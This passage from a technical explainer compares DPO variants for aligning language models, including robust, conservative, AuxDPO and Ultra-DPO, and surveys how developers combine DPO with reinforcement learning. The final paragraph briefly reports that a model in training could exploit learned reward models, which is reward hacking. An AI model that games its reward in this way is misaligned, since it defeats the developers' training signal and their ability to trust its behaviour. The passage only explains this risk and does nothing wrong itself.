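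To close this gap, they add pessimism over a set of plausible reward models, requiring the policy to improve on the reference model even under the least favourable one. They show that matching whichever reward model is closest to the current implicit reward, and adding a penalty γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), approximates this objective. Apart from a constant, the penalty is −γ · E[ log π(y | x) ] over the reference model's responses. This is Liu and colleagues' imitation term with the reference model as the baseline, so two separate derivations of pessimism lead to the same fix.

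For their main experiment, Fisch and colleagues used a reward model, the oracle, to relabel a dataset of Reddit summaries. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent in the full relabelled data. The oracle also scored the final policies.

When the longer summary was preferred in half the training pairs or fewer, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. The best version used five reward models, trained on subsets with different length preferences. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60 per cent of pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best. DPO with the KL penalty but no distillation did no better than the distillation methods. This is unsurprising, since caution about unseen responses does not correct misleading labels in the training data.

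The five-model result depends on knowing the bias in advance, because Fisch and colleagues varied the same feature that they had distorted. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model gave no gain. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, to which they added no bias, single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2 per cent of their direct comparisons, while the five-model version beat DPO by 49.7 to 46.9 per cent. An explicit reward model can therefore make offline training more robust without new samples, but mainly when the preference data are skewed.

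### Correcting the loss for bad labels

If the rate of random label errors is known, a developer can correct for it without a reward model. Let ℓ be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled, ℓ′ the loss with the label reversed, and ε the share of flipped labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's robust DPO minimises

( (1 − ε) ℓ − ε ℓ′ ) / (1 − 2ε)

*Provably Robust DPO: Aligning Language Models with Noisy Feedback* adjusts the DPO loss so that, averaged over random label flips, it equals the loss on clean labels. For policies of a simple form with d parameters, trained on n comparisons with a fraction ε of labels flipped, the paper proves an error bound of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε). Flipping 10 per cent of labels multiplies the bound by 1.25. Flipping 40 per cent multiplies it by 5, so reaching the same bound takes 25 times as many comparisons as clean labels would. In experiments on film reviews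 and Anthropic's dialogues, robust DPO was less sensitive to noise than ordinary DPO.

But the correction makes the problem of unlimited margins worse. With ε = 0.1, the loss is 1.125 ℓ − 0.125 ℓ′. As the margin on a pair grows, ℓ approaches zero while ℓ′ keeps growing, so the corrected loss falls without limit. Conservative DPO adds the reversed loss rather than subtracting it, giving (1 − ε) ℓ + ε ℓ′. This loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1. It no longer recovers the clean loss on average, but it stops the policy from becoming certain because of one label.

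Distributionally robust methods train a policy for data that differ from the recorded sample by minimising the worst average loss over all reweightings of the sample within a set distance. If KL divergence measures that distance, each pair's weight in the worst case is proportional to e^(loss/τ), where a smaller τ means more caution. With τ = 1, a pair that the policy ranks wrongly with a margin of 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of one it ranks correctly with the same margin.

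Giving more weight to difficult pairs helps if they come from users or subjects that the data underrepresent. If they are difficult because their labels are wrong, the extra weight goes to the errors. Dr. DPO, which Junkang Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024 and also described as distributionally robust, instead gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. A developer therefore has to decide whether high losses indicate neglected preferences or mistakes, and cannot do so from the loss alone.

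### Adding variables for what the policy cannot express

None of these changes addresses a policy that is unable to represent the true reward. For that case, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives every response in the dataset an extra adjustable number δ. The margin for a pair becomes

βh + δ⁺ − δ⁻

AuxDPO's extra numbers, δ, absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so fitting that part no longer distorts the policy. Without a constraint, they could absorb the whole reward, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to changes in reward that would not alter RLHF's best policy, at least for small movements away from the reference model. The average of δ · ∇log π_ref over the reference model's responses must be zero, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters.

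Their example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 for A, B and C shows how this works. The policy's single parameter θ raises A and lowers B by the same amount, so the restriction is that A and B have equal δ. The rewards then split in only one way:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

The first part belongs to the policy and gives θ = −0.5 when β = 1. The probabilities are then 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31, and the average reward is 2.20. These values don't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, whereas ordinary DPO's average reward fell to 1.85 when comparisons of A with C dominated. RLHF with the true reward still does better, at 2.42, because AuxDPO is guaranteed to match it only when β is large.

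It is less clear why AuxDPO should work in a language model, which usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. If the gradients for those responses are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. The actual algorithm only penalises violations, so δ can still be nonzero, but the theorem does not show that this helps.

AuxDPO nevertheless performed well in experiments. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in subjects from law to chemistry. Accuracy rose from 25.4 per cent to 27.1 with DPO, 31.7 with IPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO 52.0. AuxDPO's lead over DPO was therefore larger when the test material was unfamiliar, which is the case that matters for robustness here.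 These experiments compare AuxDPO only with other DPO-style methods, so they do not show how much of the gap to RLHF it closes.

### Scoring fresh samples with the policy's own reward

Ultra-DPO, the method that He and colleagues propose, restores the fresh samples but not the reward model. Each training step combines an ordinary DPO update on a human-labelled pair with an update on several new responses from the current policy. The algorithm scores each new response by its implicit reward, subtracts the group's average, and makes responses with above-average scores more likely. A separate KL penalty applies to the new responses. The objective to maximise is

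DPO objective + λ · E[ β₁ log( π/π_ref ) − β₂ log( π/π_ref ) ]

where the average runs over the policy's own responses. The first term in the brackets is the implicit reward, which the algorithm treats as a fixed score, and the second is the penalty. The size of λ sets the influence of the new responses.

The gradient of the added part is proportional to

(β₁ − β₂) · E[ log( π/π_ref ) · ∇log π ]

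and the expectation in it is exactly the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). If β₂ is larger than β₁, Ultra-DPO therefore adds a KL penalty on fresh samples, much like Song and colleagues' method. If the two are equal, the added part has no effect on average. He and colleagues got their best results with β₁ larger than β₂, where the added part rewards the policy for moving further from the reference model.

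This can help even though the implicit reward generalises poorly, because it amplifies what the policy has already learned from human labels, but it can't supply new judgements. In the three-response example with true rewards of 1, 0 and 2, optimising the same rewards at β = 0.5 instead of 1 raises the share of the best response from 47 to 73 per cent and the average reward from 1.38 to 1.71. But if the implicit reward mistakenly scores the worst response at 3, the same change in β raises that response's share from 68 to 89 per cent and lowers the true average reward from 0.49 to 0.19.

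Amplification is thus worthwhile as long as the implicit reward ranks the policy's current responses correctly more often than not, and something corrects its mistakes. The DPO term provides some of that correction, because each step also fits real human labels. He et al. found that the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs levelled off after about half of the human data, while the win rate kept improving. On their account, self-scoring makes use of the model's ability to judge responses, which matures before its ability to write them.

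On HH-RLHF, Ultra-DPO won 87.8 per cent of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model, while DPO won 84.3 per cent and GRPO 81.6. When trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2, it had a length-controlled win rate of 77.9 per cent against the starting model, compared with 68.7 for DPO and 74.6 for the next-best method, an online version of IPO. When trained on half of the HH-RLHF labels, it beat every offline method trained on all of them.

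Ultra-DPO differs from RLHF and online DPO not only in the source of its scores but also in that it kept training on human pairs alongside the new responses. The human pairs may explain much of the gain. Far from the reference model, the policies trained online with a reward model ranked fewer than half of held-out human pairs correctly, while Ultra-DPO stayed above 55 per cent. Adding the same DPO term on human pairs to reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model would show whether the implicit reward contributes anything that an explicit one would not.

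He and colleagues also found that when they fixed β₁ at 0.05 and reduced β₂ towards zero, the KL divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell. They acknowledge that the implicit reward handles new wording poorly, which can make its scores for newly generated responses less reliable. Ultra-DPO also needs more compute than DPO because it has to generate responses throughout training.

### What developers do

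Large developers have rarely relied on DPO alone. Meta came close with Llama 3 (2024), and reported that DPO needed less computation than PPO and performed better, especially at following instructions. But Meta still trained an explicit reward model to select responses for fine-tuning, and repeated the whole process in rounds. It also added a supervised loss on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2, to stop their probability from falling. Liu and colleagues derived the same loss from the pessimistic game.

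By 2025, open recipes that included DPO usually used it alongside reinforcement learning. Ai2 trained OLMo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, much of it with answers that a program can check. For DPO, Ai2 paired responses from a strong model with responses from a much weaker one. Further fine-tuning on the strong model's responses alone made OLMo 3 worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. Reinforcement learning also gave better results when it started from the DPO model rather than the fine-tuned one.

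Meta reversed the order for Llama 4 in April 2025, using a light round of fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO. It reported that too much fine-tuning and DPO beforehand restricted the model's exploration during reinforcement learning and hurt its reasoning, programming and mathematics. Meta used DPO at the end to fix remaining problems with response quality. The two reports do not necessarily conflict, since a moderate amount of DPO may prepare a model for reinforcement learning, while a large amount may restrict its exploration.

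Other developers left DPO out. Alibaba had used DPO before GRPO for Qwen2.5, but its main recipe for Qwen3 (2025) lists only supervised and reinforcement learning stages. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) also relied on GRPO. Hugging Face instead trained SmolLM3 (2025), a small model with 3 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning and a variant of DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

The move to reinforcement learning was only partly a return to explicit reward models. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because the model being trained could exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them would complicate the pipeline. It used rules to check answers instead, and kept learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no such rules exist.
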